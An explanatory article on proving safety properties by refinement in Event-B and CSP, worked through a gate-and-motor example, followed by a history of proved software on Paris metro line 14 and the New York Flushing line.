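# Formal verification of autonomous and safety-critical systems by refinement in Event-B and CSP

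## How refinement works in Event-B and CSP

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system or its design has the properties its builders claim. Engineers use it mostly where a fault can kill people, as in railway signalling, aircraft controls, medical devices and, more recently, robots and vehicles that act without a human operator. Refinement is a way of organising such a proof. The engineers first write a simple model that states what the system must never do. They then write a more detailed model and prove that it allows nothing the simple one rules out. They repeat this step until the model is close enough to a program or a machine to build from. Because this is proved at every step, the prohibitions in the first model also hold in the last.

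Event-B describes a system as a set of variables that change when certain events happen. It grew out of Jean-Raymond Abrial's B method, in which engineers refine a specification all the way down to code, as the builders of a driverless metro line in Paris did. CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), introduced by Tony Hoare, is a process algebra. It describes a system by the sequences of events the system can take part in, and it has operators for combining small processes into larger ones.

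### Models, and why anyone proves things about them

In the introduction to his Event-B textbook, Abrial compares a formal model to a blueprint. Engineers can use a car's blueprint for calculations before the car is built, although they cannot drive it. An Event-B model has a state, made of constants and variables, and a set of events. Each event has a guard, the condition that must hold for the event to occur, and an action, which changes some of the variables. If no guard is true, the model is deadlocked. If several are true, one of those events happens, and the model does not determine which. Events take no time and never happen simultaneously. The model also includes the controller's surroundings, such as the gate of a machine it controls.

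Abrial puts the cost of testing at twice that of development or more. He thinks the main weakness of testing is the lack of any independent statement of what the right result would have been, more than the cases that testers miss. Missed cases are still a serious problem. A system with fifty on/off variables has about 10¹⁵ possible states, and testing a million of them every second would take more than 35 years. A proof can cover all of them at once because the argument doesn't depend on any particular state.

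A proof about a model does not show that the model matches the real system. If an electrician has crossed two wires, the machine is dangerous even though the theorem is still true. Abrial would like testing to become just a routine confirmation of a design that people have already reasoned through. That seems right for a controller's logic but too optimistic for its wiring.

### A gate and a motor

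Take a machine with a dangerous moving part behind a gate. The motor may run only while the gate is closed. A first attempt in Event-B, with the notation slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
variables   motor ∈ {on, off},  gate ∈ {open, closed}
invariant   motor = on ⇒ gate = closed

initially   motor := off,  gate := open

close   when gate = open                    then gate := closed
open    when gate = closed                  then gate := open
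start   when motor = off ∧ gate = closed    then motor := on
stop    when motor = on                     then motor := off
```

The invariant is a statement about the variables that must be true in every reachable state. The arrow ⇒ means "implies". To establish an invariant, one argues by induction: it holds at the start, and every event that begins in a state where it holds also ends in one. A tool turns this into a list of proof obligations, logical statements that someone or something must prove, one for each pairing of an event with an invariant. Write *v* for the variables before the event and *v′* for the same variables afterwards. The obligation is then

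```
I(v), G(v), Q(v, v′)  ⊢  I(v′)
```

where I is the invariant, G the guard and Q the effect of the action. The sign ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows from the left.

Three of the four events give no trouble. After `close` the gate is closed, so the invariant holds whatever the motor is doing. The guard of `start` already contains the condition that the invariant requires. After `stop` the motor is off, and the implication is true for want of a premise. For `open`, the obligation reads

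```
motor = on ⇒ gate = closed,  gate = closed  ⊢  motor = on ⇒ open = closed
```

Since open and closed are different values, the right-hand side can be true only if the motor is off, and nothing on the left implies that. A state with the motor running behind a closed gate satisfies both hypotheses, and in that state someone can open the gate. The failed proof points to its own repair, because the fact it lacks is `motor = off`. Put that into the guard, and the obligation becomes trivial:

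```
open    when gate = closed ∧ motor = off    then gate := open
```

The new guard holds for the real machine only if something, such as a lock, keeps the gate shut while the motor runs. Another designer might leave the gate unlocked and wire it so that opening it cuts the power. In the model, the `open` event would then also set `motor := off`, which preserves the invariant too. Both proofs are correct, but which one applies depends on the machine's hardware.

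Abrial works through a larger version of this example in *A Mechanical Press Controller* (2008), a later chapter of the textbook. The press has a motor, a clutch, a door and four buttons, and one of its safety requirements is that the door must be closed when the clutch is engaged. He finds guards and invariants largely by writing events that are too permissive, attempting the proofs, and using the one that fails to identify the missing condition. He adds no extra guards to physical events, such as the motor coming to a halt, because a controller can't control them and can only choose when to send a command. The gate example broke this rule.

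Because of that rule, Abrial needs four invariants instead of one to prove that the clutch is engaged only while the motor works. They can be summarized as one condition: if the clutch is engaged, or the command to engage it has already been sent, then the motor is working and its current command is still to work. While reusing the pattern for the clutch and the door, he notices a missing requirement, that the door must also be open whenever the motor is stopped. Adding it makes one of the earlier safety requirements redundant, along with a whole refinement step.

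### Putting a sensor between the gate and the controller

In the first model, the guard of `start` refers to the gate itself. No real controller has access to that. It has a reading. The refined model therefore adds a variable for the sensor, and the new `start` may mention only the sensor:

```
gluing invariant   sensor = closed ⇒ gate = closed

initially   motor := off,  gate := open,  sensor := open

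close   when gate = open                     then gate := closed
read    when gate = closed ∧ sensor = open   then sensor := closed
start   when motor = off ∧ sensor = closed   then motor := on
stop    when motor = on                      then motor := off
open    when gate = closed ∧ motor = off     then gate := open, sensor := open
```

A gluing invariant links the variables of a detailed model to those of the abstract model it refines. One such invariant is that whenever a gate's sensor reads closed, the gate is closed.

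For the refinement to hold, each detailed event may be possible only in situations where its abstract counterpart was possible too. This condition goes by the name of guard strengthening. For `start` it reads

```
sensor = closed ⇒ gate = closed,  motor = off,  sensor = closed
    ⊢  motor = off ∧ gate = closed
```

and one step of logic settles it. Nobody has to prove the original safety property again. Every state that the refined machine can reach corresponds to a state of the first machine, and there the property already holds.

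The gluing invariant needs its own proof. After `close`, the gate is closed, so the invariant holds whatever the sensor reads. The event `read` sets the sensor to closed only when the gate is closed. The event `open` changes the gate and sensor together, as an electrical contact would if it broke as soon as the gate began to move.

This model already contains a delay. Between `close` and `read`, the gate is closed while the sensor still reads open. The delay is harmless, because all it costs is waiting time. A delay in the other direction is a different matter. Suppose `open` moves only the gate, and the sensor catches up at some later `read`. The obligation for `open` becomes

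```
sensor = closed ⇒ gate = closed,  gate = closed,  motor = off
    ⊢  sensor = closed ⇒ open = closed
```

which holds only if the sensor already reads open. In ordinary use it reads closed, since the gate was closed a moment ago. The proof fails, and a short run shows why it ought to: `close`, `read`, `open`, `start`. The motor is now running with the gate open, although `start` happened strictly in accordance with its guard. The guard-strengthening proof for `start` is still valid on paper, since it takes the gluing invariant as a hypothesis. It is the hypothesis that has become false.

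One repair is a mechanical latch that breaks the contact before it frees the gate. Another is to weaken the invariant to something like "the gate was closed 50 milliseconds ago" and combine it with a bound on how fast the gate can swing. The second repair requires the model to include clocks and continuous motion, which modellers also need when they model how trains are kept apart on a shared track.

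Colley and Butler (2014), in *An Introduction to using Event-B for Cyber-Physical System Specification and Design*, use the same construction for an aircraft's landing gear. Their system-level property is that the door is open whenever the gear is retracting. The refined model splits this into two properties: if the gear is retracting, the retract signal is on, and if the signal is on, the door is open. A gluing invariant formally expresses the match between a controller's picture of a process and the process itself. Colley and Butler cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warns that accidents can happen when the two no longer match.

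*A Mechanical Press Controller* uses a single variable, `door_sensor`, for both the door and the sensor's reading of it. The model therefore assumes that the reading matches the door, whereas the gate model has to prove it. This assumption is reasonable for a simple switch, because engineers know how switches fail and can pick one that fails towards "open". Industrial users of the method do state the assumption. In *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems*, Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre describe controllers for the screen doors on railway platforms, which their company ClearSy developed from a proved B model. They write that the proof guarantees correct behaviour as long as none of the system's components fails.

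If a camera and a neural network supply the reading instead of a switch, the Event-B model barely changes. The guard of `start` and the proof of guard strengthening stay the same. But the gluing invariant is now the claim that the network never outputs "closed" for any image the camera could take of a gate that is not closed. This claim was the easiest to accept for a switch, but it is hard to prove for a network. A neural network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training data rather than a written design, so it lacks the guards and actions that made the earlier proofs easy. Nobody has a definition of "any image the camera could take" either. Refinement isolates this claim and shows that a false "closed" is worse than a false "open", since it can lead to someone losing a hand rather than just wasting time.

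### The proof obligations in general

Hoang (2013), in *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method*, sets out the rules in full. Let *v* stand for the abstract variables and *w* for the ones the refinement adds, with I the abstract invariant and J the gluing invariant. The abstract event has guard G and effect Q, and the detailed event has guard H and effect R. The main obligations for a refinement step are then these:

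| Obligation | What has to follow | In the gate example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant preservation | I, J, H, R ⊢ J(v′, w′) | After `open`, a "closed" reading still implies a closed gate |
| Guard strengthening | I, J, H ⊢ G | If the refined `start` is possible, so is the original |
| Simulation | I, J, H, R ⊢ Q | The refined `start` does to the motor what the original did |
| Variant | I, J, H, R ⊢ V′ < V, with V a natural number | Each `read` uses up something finite |

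There is also a feasibility condition: an event whose guard holds must have at least one possible outcome.

Simulation requires that a detailed event change the old variables only in ways the abstract event could have. A new event such as `read` has no abstract counterpart, so the modeller compares it with an implicit event called skip, which does nothing. `read` passes because it changes neither the motor nor the gate.

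The case is less simple when old variables disappear and new ones replace them, a step known as data refinement. The modeller then has to prove that for every detailed step there *exists* an abstract step to match it. In the shorthand of the table, the obligation becomes

```
I, J, H, R  ⊢  for some x and v′:  G and Q hold, and so does J(v′, w′)
```

Here *x* stands for any parameters of the abstract event, and *v′* for the values that event would give the abstract variables. Provers are bad at finding values that satisfy an existential statement, so in Event-B the modeller supplies a witness, an explicit formula for the abstract value. Hoang's running example is a club that offers courses. His abstract event opens any number of courses at once, while the detailed event opens a single course *c*. The witness states that the new set of open courses equals the old set with *c* added. With this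 witness, the existential statement splits into the ordinary obligations in the table.

New events could run forever and prevent the original events from ever occurring. To rule this out, the modeller defines a variant, a quantity V that cannot fall below zero, and proves that each new event lowers it. For `read`, let V be 1 when the gate is closed and the sensor reads open, and 0 otherwise. Each `read` lowers V from 1 to 0, and only another opening and closing of the gate can raise it again. If `read` had no guard and could copy the gate's position repeatedly, no such V could exist. When the proof depends on details that will be added later, the modeller may mark the event as anticipated. The event must then not increase V for now, and a later refinement must show that it decreases V.

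### The same machine in CSP

In CSP, the expression `a → P` is a process that performs the event a and then behaves like P. The expression `P □ Q` offers its surroundings a choice between the first events of P and those of Q. With these two operators, the safe machine takes three lines:

```
OPENED  = close → CLOSED
CLOSED  = open → OPENED  □  start → RUNNING
RUNNING = stop → CLOSED
```

The machine begins as OPENED. It no longer has variables, and only its position in the pattern represents its state. A trace is a finite sequence of events that a process can perform. OPENED has infinitely many traces, including the empty trace ⟨⟩, ⟨close⟩, ⟨close, open⟩, ⟨close, start⟩ and ⟨close, start, stop⟩. The invariant of the Event-B model becomes the property that no `open` occurs between a `start` and the next `stop`.

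CSP makes no distinction in kind between a specification and an implementation. Both are processes, and the second refines the first in the traces model when

```
traces(Implementation) ⊆ traces(Specification)
```

Take OPENED as the specification, and as the implementation a machine with the original mistake, whose gate opens even while the motor runs:

```
OPENED2  = close → CLOSED2
CLOSED2  = open → OPENED2  □  start → RUNNING2
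RUNNING2 = stop → CLOSED2  □  open → EXPOSED2
EXPOSED2 = stop → OPENED2  □  close → RUNNING2
```

The two machines agree on every trace of one or two events, but the faulty machine can perform ⟨close, start, open⟩ and the specification cannot, so the inclusion fails. A refinement checker finds this trace automatically by stepping through both processes together. The same fault left an Event-B obligation without a proof, but in CSP it appears as a sequence of events that an engineer could reproduce on the machine.

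Modellers seldom write a whole system as one process. They would more likely describe the parts,

```
GATE  = close → open → GATE
MOTOR = start → stop → MOTOR
```

and let them run independently, which is plainly unsafe because `start` is possible at once. Then they add a controller in parallel that must agree to every event. When two processes have to agree on everything, the traces of the pair are exactly those the two have in common. Adding a controller of this sort can therefore only remove behaviour. With OPENED in the role of the controller, the combination has precisely the traces of OPENED. Refinement in CSP also respects context: if Q refines P, then any system with Q in one of its slots refines the same system with P there. A team can thus replace one part of a design by something more detailed without checking the rest again.

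### Machines that do nothing

The CSP process STOP never performs any event, so its only trace is the empty one. Every process has the empty trace, so STOP refines every specification in the traces model. Under this model, a machine with a jammed gate and no power therefore correctly implements a safe machine's specification.

Event-B has the same gap. If we delete the event `read` from the refined model, the sensor always reads open and the motor can never start. The gluing invariant still holds, because its premise is never true, and the remaining events still satisfy guard strengthening and simulation.

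To catch such cases, CSP models also record what a process can refuse. A failure is a pair (s, X): after the trace s, the process can be in a stable state, one with no internal step pending, in which it refuses every event in the set X. Failures refinement requires every trace and every failure of the implementation to also be one of the specification. Before any event has happened, OPENED can refuse `open`, `start` and `stop`, but not `close`. STOP can refuse `close`, so it no longer passes as a refinement of OPENED.

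The machine with the dead sensor is a better test because it never deadlocks. Someone can keep opening and closing its gate indefinitely. The machine therefore meets Event-B's optional deadlock-freeness obligation, which requires only that some event always be possible. Failures refinement exposes the fault because the machine refuses `start` after ⟨close⟩, which the specification does not allow.

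Failures also distinguish two kinds of choice that can have the same traces. If the middle line of the safe machine used internal choice (⊓) instead of □, the traces would be identical, but the machine would select whether to offer `open` or `start`, and an operator pressing the start button might get no response. Mestel and Roscoe (2019), in *Translating between models of concurrency*, count at least six CSP models based on finite observations like these, each recording a different amount of detail.

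CSP can hide events, which makes them internal and invisible from outside. Hiding an unguarded `read` can produce a process that polls its sensor for ever and never responds, which is called divergence. Such a process never reaches a stable state, so it has no stable failures and would pass a check based on stable failures alone. The failures-divergences model records the traces after which endless internal activity can begin, and treats the process as capable of any behaviour from that point on. A process that can diverge therefore cannot refine a divergence-free specification.

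### What survives a refinement step

Refinement preserves safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. In Event-B, an invariant proved of the first model also holds of the last when restated in the new variables using the gluing invariants. In CSP, a refined process still satisfies the original's trace specification, because its traces are a subset of the original's, which are a subset of those the specification allows.

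Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens, and standard refinement does not preserve them. *A CSP account of Event-B refinement* (Schneider, Treharne and Wehrheim, 2011) expresses the Event-B obligations in CSP terms as inclusion of traces, divergences and infinite traces, but not failures. The variant ensures that new events cause no divergence once they are hidden. This is consistent with the dead sensor example, because the standard obligations stop a refinement from adding forbidden behaviour or looping forever on its new events but allow it to drop wanted behaviour.

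Stock, Leuschel and Mashkoor (2025), in *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B*, supply the missing check on refusals, which they compare only in states where no new event is possible. An abstract event that is split into several detailed ones counts as refused only if all of them are refused. They prove that, for finite models, every trace of the abstract machine has a counterpart in the detailed one, provided the abstract machine is "event deterministic", meaning that the same trace always leads to the same set of available events. Plain CSP does not guarantee this, because a process that can only do *a* refines one that chooses internally between *a* and *b*, even though *b* is no longer possible.

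Stock and colleagues found problems when they applied the check to existing models. A railway interlocking model from Abrial's textbook failed because one of its new events could happen endlessly without changing the state, as with the unguarded `read`. After fixing this, they found that the abstract model allowed combinations of train routes that the detailed model ruled out. They tightened the abstract model, which reduced it from 81 states to 56. In a model of a dialysis machine, an event that sets the patient's values was always possible and so could repeat forever. They changed the model so that the event could happen only once. This change seems intended to satisfy the check rather than to reflect how dialysis works, and it shows how trying to get a clean proof can make a model less accurate.

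Even this stronger refinement guarantees only that the desired event remains possible. An operator of the gate machine could open and close the gate forever without pressing start. Proving that the motor eventually runs requires a fairness assumption about which events eventually occur, and a separate argument. According to Stock and colleagues, researchers have proposed extra Event-B proof obligations for such properties, but these never became part of the standard set.

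Events in Event-B have no duration, and ordinary CSP records the order of events but not when they happen. Modellers therefore have to add a clock before they can state a requirement that the motor must stop within 200 milliseconds. Extensions such as Timed CSP and tock-CSP add time to CSP; tock-CSP marks the passage of time with a special event, *tock*. Colley and Butler advise that modellers often have to introduce time quite early in the chain of refinements.

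Probability is the hardest thing to express in standard Event-B and CSP. When two events are possible, neither language assigns them probabilities, and a refinement may settle the choice either way. The gate model therefore cannot include a statement such as "the sensor is wrong once in a million closings". Tests of a learned component usually produce such an error rate, but the gluing invariant requires that the error never occur.

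### Tools, and what they cost

Rodin is an open-source platform that generates the proof obligations of an Event-B model and tries to prove them. Atelier B is the industrial tool for the B method. ProB runs B and Event-B models step by step and also model-checks them, which means it automatically searches their states for property violations. FDR (Failures-Divergences Refinement) checks refinement between CSP processes, and Mestel and Roscoe note that its fourth version also handles traces and stable failures.

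Proof takes human effort. Hoang's course-management model, a teaching example with two refinement steps, produced 57 proof obligations, 29 of them from the data refinement. Rodin proved 50 automatically and left seven for a person to guide. These counts exclude the larger effort of finding invariants strong enough for the proofs to succeed, as Abrial's four invariants for one clutch suggest. But the result is general. In Colley and Butler's example, a counter y must stay between x and x + C. With the guard y < x + C on the event that increases y, one short proof covers all values of x, y and C.

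If the guard is mistyped as y ≤ x + C, a model checker is the better tool because it can find the fault without anyone having to think of an invariant. With C set to 2 and x and y starting at 0, y reaches 3 after three steps and the checker reports the fault. But if the search had found nothing, the modeller would have learned only about the values tried.

The other drawback of model checking is that the number of states grows quickly with detail. The interlocking model of Stock and colleagues went from 81 states to 3,508 in a single refinement. Their dialysis model went from 484 to 16,968, even after they had restricted it to make the search finite. On an ordinary desktop computer, the dialysis model's failures-divergences check took about four seconds, compared with about half a second for traces alone. These are small models, chosen because ProB could explore them completely. By contrast,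 Ye, Foster and Woodcock (2023) report in *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* that a version of FDR running on a computer cluster can handle around 10¹² states after compression, equivalent to about 10²⁰ without it.

A model's data types and conditions can limit what FDR can check, as can its size. Ye and colleagues work with RoboChart, a graphical language for robot software whose semantics are defined in CSP. They found that FDR could handle only some of RoboChart's data types and could not solve conditions of the form "for all x". They moved the definitions into Isabelle, a general theorem prover, where a formula can represent infinitely many states. They still had to translate their robot models by hand, and they used FDR again to check that the original CSP models allowed the runs they obtained.

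Proof and counterexample search work well together, which is why Rodin supports ProB as a plug-in. When an automatic proof fails, the modeller cannot tell at first whether the statement is false or the prover is too weak. A quick search for a counterexample on a small instance often settles the question before the modeller spends time trying to prove a false statement.

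## Software for a driverless metro line in Paris

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened on 15 October 1998 as a driverless line with seven stations and 7.2 kilometres of track. Its trains could run 85 seconds apart in automatic operation. Matra Transport International, later part of Siemens, developed the safety software in the B method because its customer, the Paris transport operator RATP, required it.

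RATP's distrust of testing came from an earlier project, SACEM, the system that has supervised speed and spacing on the suburban line RER A since the late 1980s. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) reports that SACEM had already passed validation when trial runs on the track showed unsafe behaviour. A group of experts that included Jean-Raymond Abrial then tried to prove the finished software correct by hand. This work uncovered about twenty design and coding errors and caused a year's delay, according to *B* (Pelhate, 2001), a set of slides from RATP's safety software group. RATP went on to fund the development of Atelier B and required Matra to use the B method on the new line.

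### What the software had to do

*Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes three kinds of computer: one for the whole line, one for each section of track and one aboard each equipped train. The trackside computers work out which stretches of track might be occupied and send every automatic train a target point that it must not pass. The onboard computer keeps the train short of its target and reports its position. RATP also wanted to run manually driven trains on the line. The software cannot control these trains, and their drivers can pass a stop signal, so it has to protect the automatic trains from them.

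The functions developed in B included locating trains, supervising their speed, braking them automatically and exchanging commands with the signalling and the platform doors (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026, *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*).

### From a set of trains to lines of Ada

*RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems* (Chartier, 2007) gives a typical safety property: only an equipped train that is located and in automatic mode can have a target. A much simplified B model can express this property using sets of trains.

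```
invariant   targeted ⊆ equipped ∩ located ∩ automatic

lose(t)     located := located − {t},  targeted := targeted − {t}
```

The operation `lose` describes what happens when the system no longer knows where train t is. Both sets change at the same moment, so the invariant still holds afterwards.

Ada programs of this kind store arrays, so a refinement replaces each set by an array with one true-or-false entry per train. The gluing invariant is that t belongs to `targeted` exactly when `has_target(t)` is true, and likewise for the other sets. The last refinement then reads:

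```
is_located(t) := FALSE;
has_target(t) := FALSE
```

Between these two assignments, the train has a target but no known position, which the invariant forbids. The proof still succeeds because B requires the invariant to hold only at the end of an operation. This is sound as long as no other program can read the arrays before the operation ends. Pelhate and Chartier therefore limit the method to sequential code that nothing interrupts, and line 14's computers ran their programs in uninterruptible cycles. B was not used for real-time behaviour or the low-level software.

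Refinement also removes choice. An abstract operation might permit any target short of the next obstacle, whereas a program has to compute a particular one. The final model uses only B0, a restricted part of the language with deterministic constructs that are simple enough for a tool to translate into Ada. To keep each proof small, the developers split the software into components. A component that uses another relies only on the other's abstract specification, not on its code.

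### The published figures

Line 14's safety software consisted of 1,150 components. Pelhate and Chartier both give about 115,000 lines of B, 27,800 proof obligations and 86,000 lines of Ada. Bonvoisin's talk slides (2017) give 150,000 lines of Ada, probably because that figure includes data as well as application code, as Boulanger and Gallardo's figure of 150,000 does.

Atelier B proved about 92% of the proof obligations automatically. A person had to guide the other 8.1%, roughly 2,250 proofs. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a system safety mailing list, puts this work at 7.1 person-months, or about fifteen proofs per working day, so most of them must have been routine. The figure doesn't include writing the models, which probably took far longer.

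The software for the Roissy airport shuttle, a later Siemens project, had 183,000 lines of B and 43,610 proof obligations. Ter Beek and colleagues report that only 3.3% of the obligations needed manual proof.

Because of the proofs, Matra did no unit tests, which check each module separately. According to Boulanger and Gallardo, Matra kept only functional tests, which check the software's external behaviour against its specification, but Pelhate's diagram of the B process also includes integration tests where B components connect to other code.

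### What RATP found with its own tests

RATP ran a second validation in parallel with Matra's. Its team examined the specifications, built a separate model of each safety function, and used these models to devise tests and judge the results. The team ran more than 5,000 tests on a real-time simulator. Boulanger and Gallardo report 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and 110 anomalies in the safety software, across three applications. Matra corrected all safety-critical anomalies before releasing the final version.

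Accounts of line 14 as a success rarely mention these numbers. Lecomte and colleagues, who work for the company that sells Atelier B, write that the safety software was still at version 1.0 in 2007, with no bug detected. Bonvoisin, writing for the operator, agrees that it never needed modification once in service. Both statements are compatible with the 110 anomalies, which date from development. Boulanger and Gallardo do not sort the anomalies by cause. Some may have occurred where the program correctly implemented a wrong specification, and others may have been in versions that Matra had not finished proving. Still, the software evidently did not pass every test at the first attempt. ClearSy's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes Claude Hennebert of RATP, who said in 1998 that it was "almost perfect the first time".

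### Requirements, translators and processors

The 400 criticisms concern the step of turning a document written in French into the first B model, which no refinement proof can check. If the document is wrong, the code will contain the same mistake even if every proof succeeds. Abrial's *Formal Methods* (2007) says that most industrial requirement documents are either almost nonexistent or far too verbose, and that modellers usually have to rewrite them. Writing the first model exposes ambiguities, but a railway engineer is needed to notice that a clear requirement is wrong. To guard against such mistakes, RATP had a separate team model the same functions.

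Errors could also enter during the translation into Ada. When programmers translate B by hand, Chartier has validators compare all of the code with the last B model. For automatic translation, ter Beek and colleagues mention certified code generators. RATP took a more elaborate precaution when it began to prove the software of signalling interlockings, the systems that lock switches and signals for a train's route. Two translators separately converted the software into the prover's language, and the prover had to show that the two results were equivalent. A separate program then checked the prover's log.

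After translation, a compiler turns the Ada into machine instructions, which a processor executes. Line 14 used a coded processor to guard against errors in both steps. Every value in memory has a coded part, and the processor calculates with the two together. Each variable also has a fixed number called its signature, and each program cycle has a date. In a small version with arithmetic modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts, the value and coded part add up to the signature plus the date. For example, if x is 30 with signature 20 in cycle 5, where the date is 5, its coded part is 92. If y is 12 with signature 40 in the same cycle, its coded part is 33.

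```
x        30 + 92 = 122 ≡ 25   = 20 + 5
y        12 + 33 =  45        = 40 + 5
x + y    42 + 23 =  65        = 20 + 40 + 5
```

To add x and y, the processor adds the values, adds the codes and subtracts one date (92 + 33 − 5 = 120 ≡ 23). The signature of the sum is 60 whatever the values of x and y, so a tool can compute it from the source code in advance and store it in read-only memory. The total is no longer 65 if the processor makes an arithmetic error, subtracts instead of adding, fetches x twice, or uses the value of y from the previous cycle. A checking circuit then puts the system into its safe state, which ultimately means stopping the trains.

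With a modulus of 97, about one random error in 97 would go undetected, so real systems use a much larger number. Chartier gives a theoretical rate of 10⁻¹² dangerous failures per hour for the processor alone and 10⁻⁹ when transmission between train and track is included. A compiler error would also produce a wrong signature, so RATP does not require a specially qualified compiler. But the check starts from the Ada source, so it cannot detect a mistake the translator made when generating that source.

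### Sensors and track data

Another of Chartier's safety properties is that the train locations computed by the software must match the actual ones. This is a gluing invariant, like the one between the gate and its sensor, and whether it holds depends on trackside equipment. Line 14 combined track circuits, which detect trains electrically, with optical barriers and the positions that trains reported.

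Errors in the description of the track are a less obvious risk. Matra kept the program generic and supplied the track layout, train characteristics and constants such as cycle times as data. The B proofs assumed facts about these data, for instance that the track circuits join up correctly along the line. A wrong entry in the data could therefore cause a correctly proved program to endanger a train.

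RATP therefore wrote a tool that reversed Matra's data generation. It reconstructed the description of the line from the data in each computer and compared it with the original. Boulanger and Gallardo write that this step alone identified a great many errors. A second program checked the safety properties of the data case by case and also found some unplanned but acceptable track layouts.

These first tools were specific to one project and hard to maintain. RATP replaced them with OVADO, in which engineers write the required properties in the B language and can reuse them on other lines. Siemens used the model checker ProB for the same purpose, following work on the San Juan metro that Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues describe in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*. In a first trial on deliberately corrupted data, ProB found four errors where the engineers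 had expected three.

In December 2019, a high-speed train in western France crossed a switch at La Milesse at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. The signalling system had displayed a limit of 170 km/h. According to ter Beek and colleagues, the accident investigators traced the wrong limit to a configuration data error that verification had missed.

### Proving a whole system in New York

The proofs for line 14 start from a software specification, whereas ClearSy's engineers started their work on the Flushing line of the New York subway from the accidents that had to be impossible: collisions, derailments over an unlocked switch, and overspeeding. Thales was fitting the line with a new control system that drives the trains automatically with an operator on board. Sabatier and Burdy (2013), in *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification*, explain the argument that ClearSy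 formalised in Event-B.

At every moment, it must be possible to assign each train a protection zone. The zones may not overlap or contain an unlocked switch or an obstacle. Each train must be able to stay inside its zone using only its own brakes if the zone stops changing. Without the condition about brakes, two trains about to collide could meet the requirements, because the crash would keep each of them in its zone.

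How far a zone extends depends on how the train is controlled. If a computer drives the train, the zone reaches to the limit the train has accepted. If the train is driven manually, the zone must include the worst possible overrun past the next trip stop, a trackside device that brakes a train passing a red signal. The proof is by induction over every way a zone can change. Releasing track behind a train is straightforward once the train can no longer roll back onto it. Shortening a zone in front is harder, because the controllers may do so only if the train is certain to stop before the new limit. Either the train's own computer must guarantee this, or enough time or distance must have passed for the train to have stopped.

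Sabatier and Burdy use a smaller example to show how hidden assumptions can be found. A dispatcher cancels a route, which turns the signal at its entrance red. If a train is near, the switch beyond the signal stays locked for a delay T. The example assumes that a driver who sees the red signal stops within a time shorter than T. If the driver is too far away to see the signal at first, the train will stop before reaching it. A closer train will have stopped by the time the delay ends. If it has stopped beyond the signal, the track circuit there detects it and the route remains locked.

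This argument is valid, but two of its premises are slightly false. The driver loses sight of the signal a little before reaching it, and the track circuit detects the train only a little after passing it. If a train stops in this gap, its driver cannot see the red signal and the system does not detect the train on the route. The train could then move off after the delay and reach an unlocked switch. Engineers therefore have to place the start of the track circuit very close to the signal.

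The proof also assumed that an axle with brakes but no motor never turns faster than the train is moving. One of the sensors that measure speed from the turning of the wheels sits on such an axle. The assumption can fail if the train slows sharply on a slippery rail, but the team judged such cases unrealistic and recorded the assumption so that others could examine it.

About half of the effort went into working out the argument in plain language with the designers, a third into modelling and proof in B, and the rest into documents and proofreading. The main result was a set of "books of assumptions" in English, which state what must be true of the equipment, the software and the staff, and who is competent to confirm it. ClearSy's engineers noticed only during the final proofs that the braking calculation could be wrong if a train first rolled backwards while its motors were cutting out.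 The slopes on the line probably ruled this out, but nobody had checked.

The Flushing proof did not cover the program code, the software's representation of the track or the relay circuits of the interlocking. On line 14, Matra did prove the code against its specification, but not that the specification was enough to prevent collisions. Bonvoisin describes a complete proof, from accidents down to code, as RATP's "Grail". Some later projects have come closer to it. After Alstom had developed its trackside controller in B, ClearSy and others used Event-B to link the train positions calculated by the software to the trains' actual positions.

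### Later lines and the European standard

Siemens took the method from line 14 to New York's Canarsie line, where equipped and unequipped trains share the track. In slides from 2007, Siemens described this as more complex because line 14 used tables computed in advance, whereas the Canarsie software calculates speed and energy continuously. Alstom used B for its Urbalis 400 system, which now runs on more than 100 lines. In New York, the assessor Battelle brought ClearSy back for the Culver line, according to ClearSy's *New York City Metro* (2020). As of 2026, ter Beek and colleagues consider validating track data with B standard practice on railways worldwide, but note that industrial use of B for writing software has recently declined outside the railways.

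RATP could not keep requiring B because European procurement rules obliged it to accept any method with an equivalent capacity for proof. In the early 2000s, only Siemens and Alstom were using B, and other suppliers turned to graphical design tools that generate code without proving it. RATP responded by supplying proof tools to some of them and, from 2010, by running its own proofs on suppliers' finished software.

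EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, allows formal methods. It grades software by safety integrity level, from 0 to 4 in the 2011 edition. In that edition's tables, as Boulanger reproduces them in *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software*, formal methods for specifying requirements are "recommended" at levels 1 and 2 and "highly recommended" at levels 3 and 4. Other techniques, such as structured methodology, are also recommended, and a supplier needs to select only one or more of the listed techniques. Formal methods are therefore not mandatory even at the highest level, although ter Beek and colleagues at one point say they are. The successor standard, EN 50716 of 2023, also covers software on the trains themselves. According to ter Beek and colleagues, it extends the strong recommendation of formal proof to all levels from 1 to 4. EN 50128 remains in force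 until all of Europe has adopted the new standard.

### Cost, defects and the missing comparison

Most statements about cost come from organisations with a stake in the method. Pelhate says software developed in B costs about as much as conventional software and is of better quality. Siemens concluded that the Canarsie project cost less overall than a conventional one would have. Neither comparison involved building the same system with both methods, so both rest on estimates.

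There is little independent evidence. Ter Beek and colleagues, one of whom works at ClearSy, know of only one cost-benefit analysis for railways. It found benefits five times as large as the costs to infrastructure managers. But it concerned a demonstration project on communication between control centres, and most of the benefit was the estimated value of time saved for passengers.

Line 14 has a good operating record, and RATP's account of it carries more weight than the supplier's, although RATP paid for Atelier B and is hardly neutral. But even a perfect record can't show that the software meets its safety target. The line operated for at most 158,000 hours in the eighteen years between its opening and Bonvoisin's account. If no dangerous failure occurred in that time, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about two per 100,000 hours. The usual target for such systems is one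 per billion hours, which is some 19,000 times lower. Sabatier and Burdy make the same point by converting this target into one failure every 114,000 years.

There is also no control group. SACEM, which its developers wrote conventionally before the experts checked it with proofs, has had no known unsafe behaviour in 26 years of service. Ter Beek and colleagues observe that railway manufacturers were all building safe products, each with its own method.

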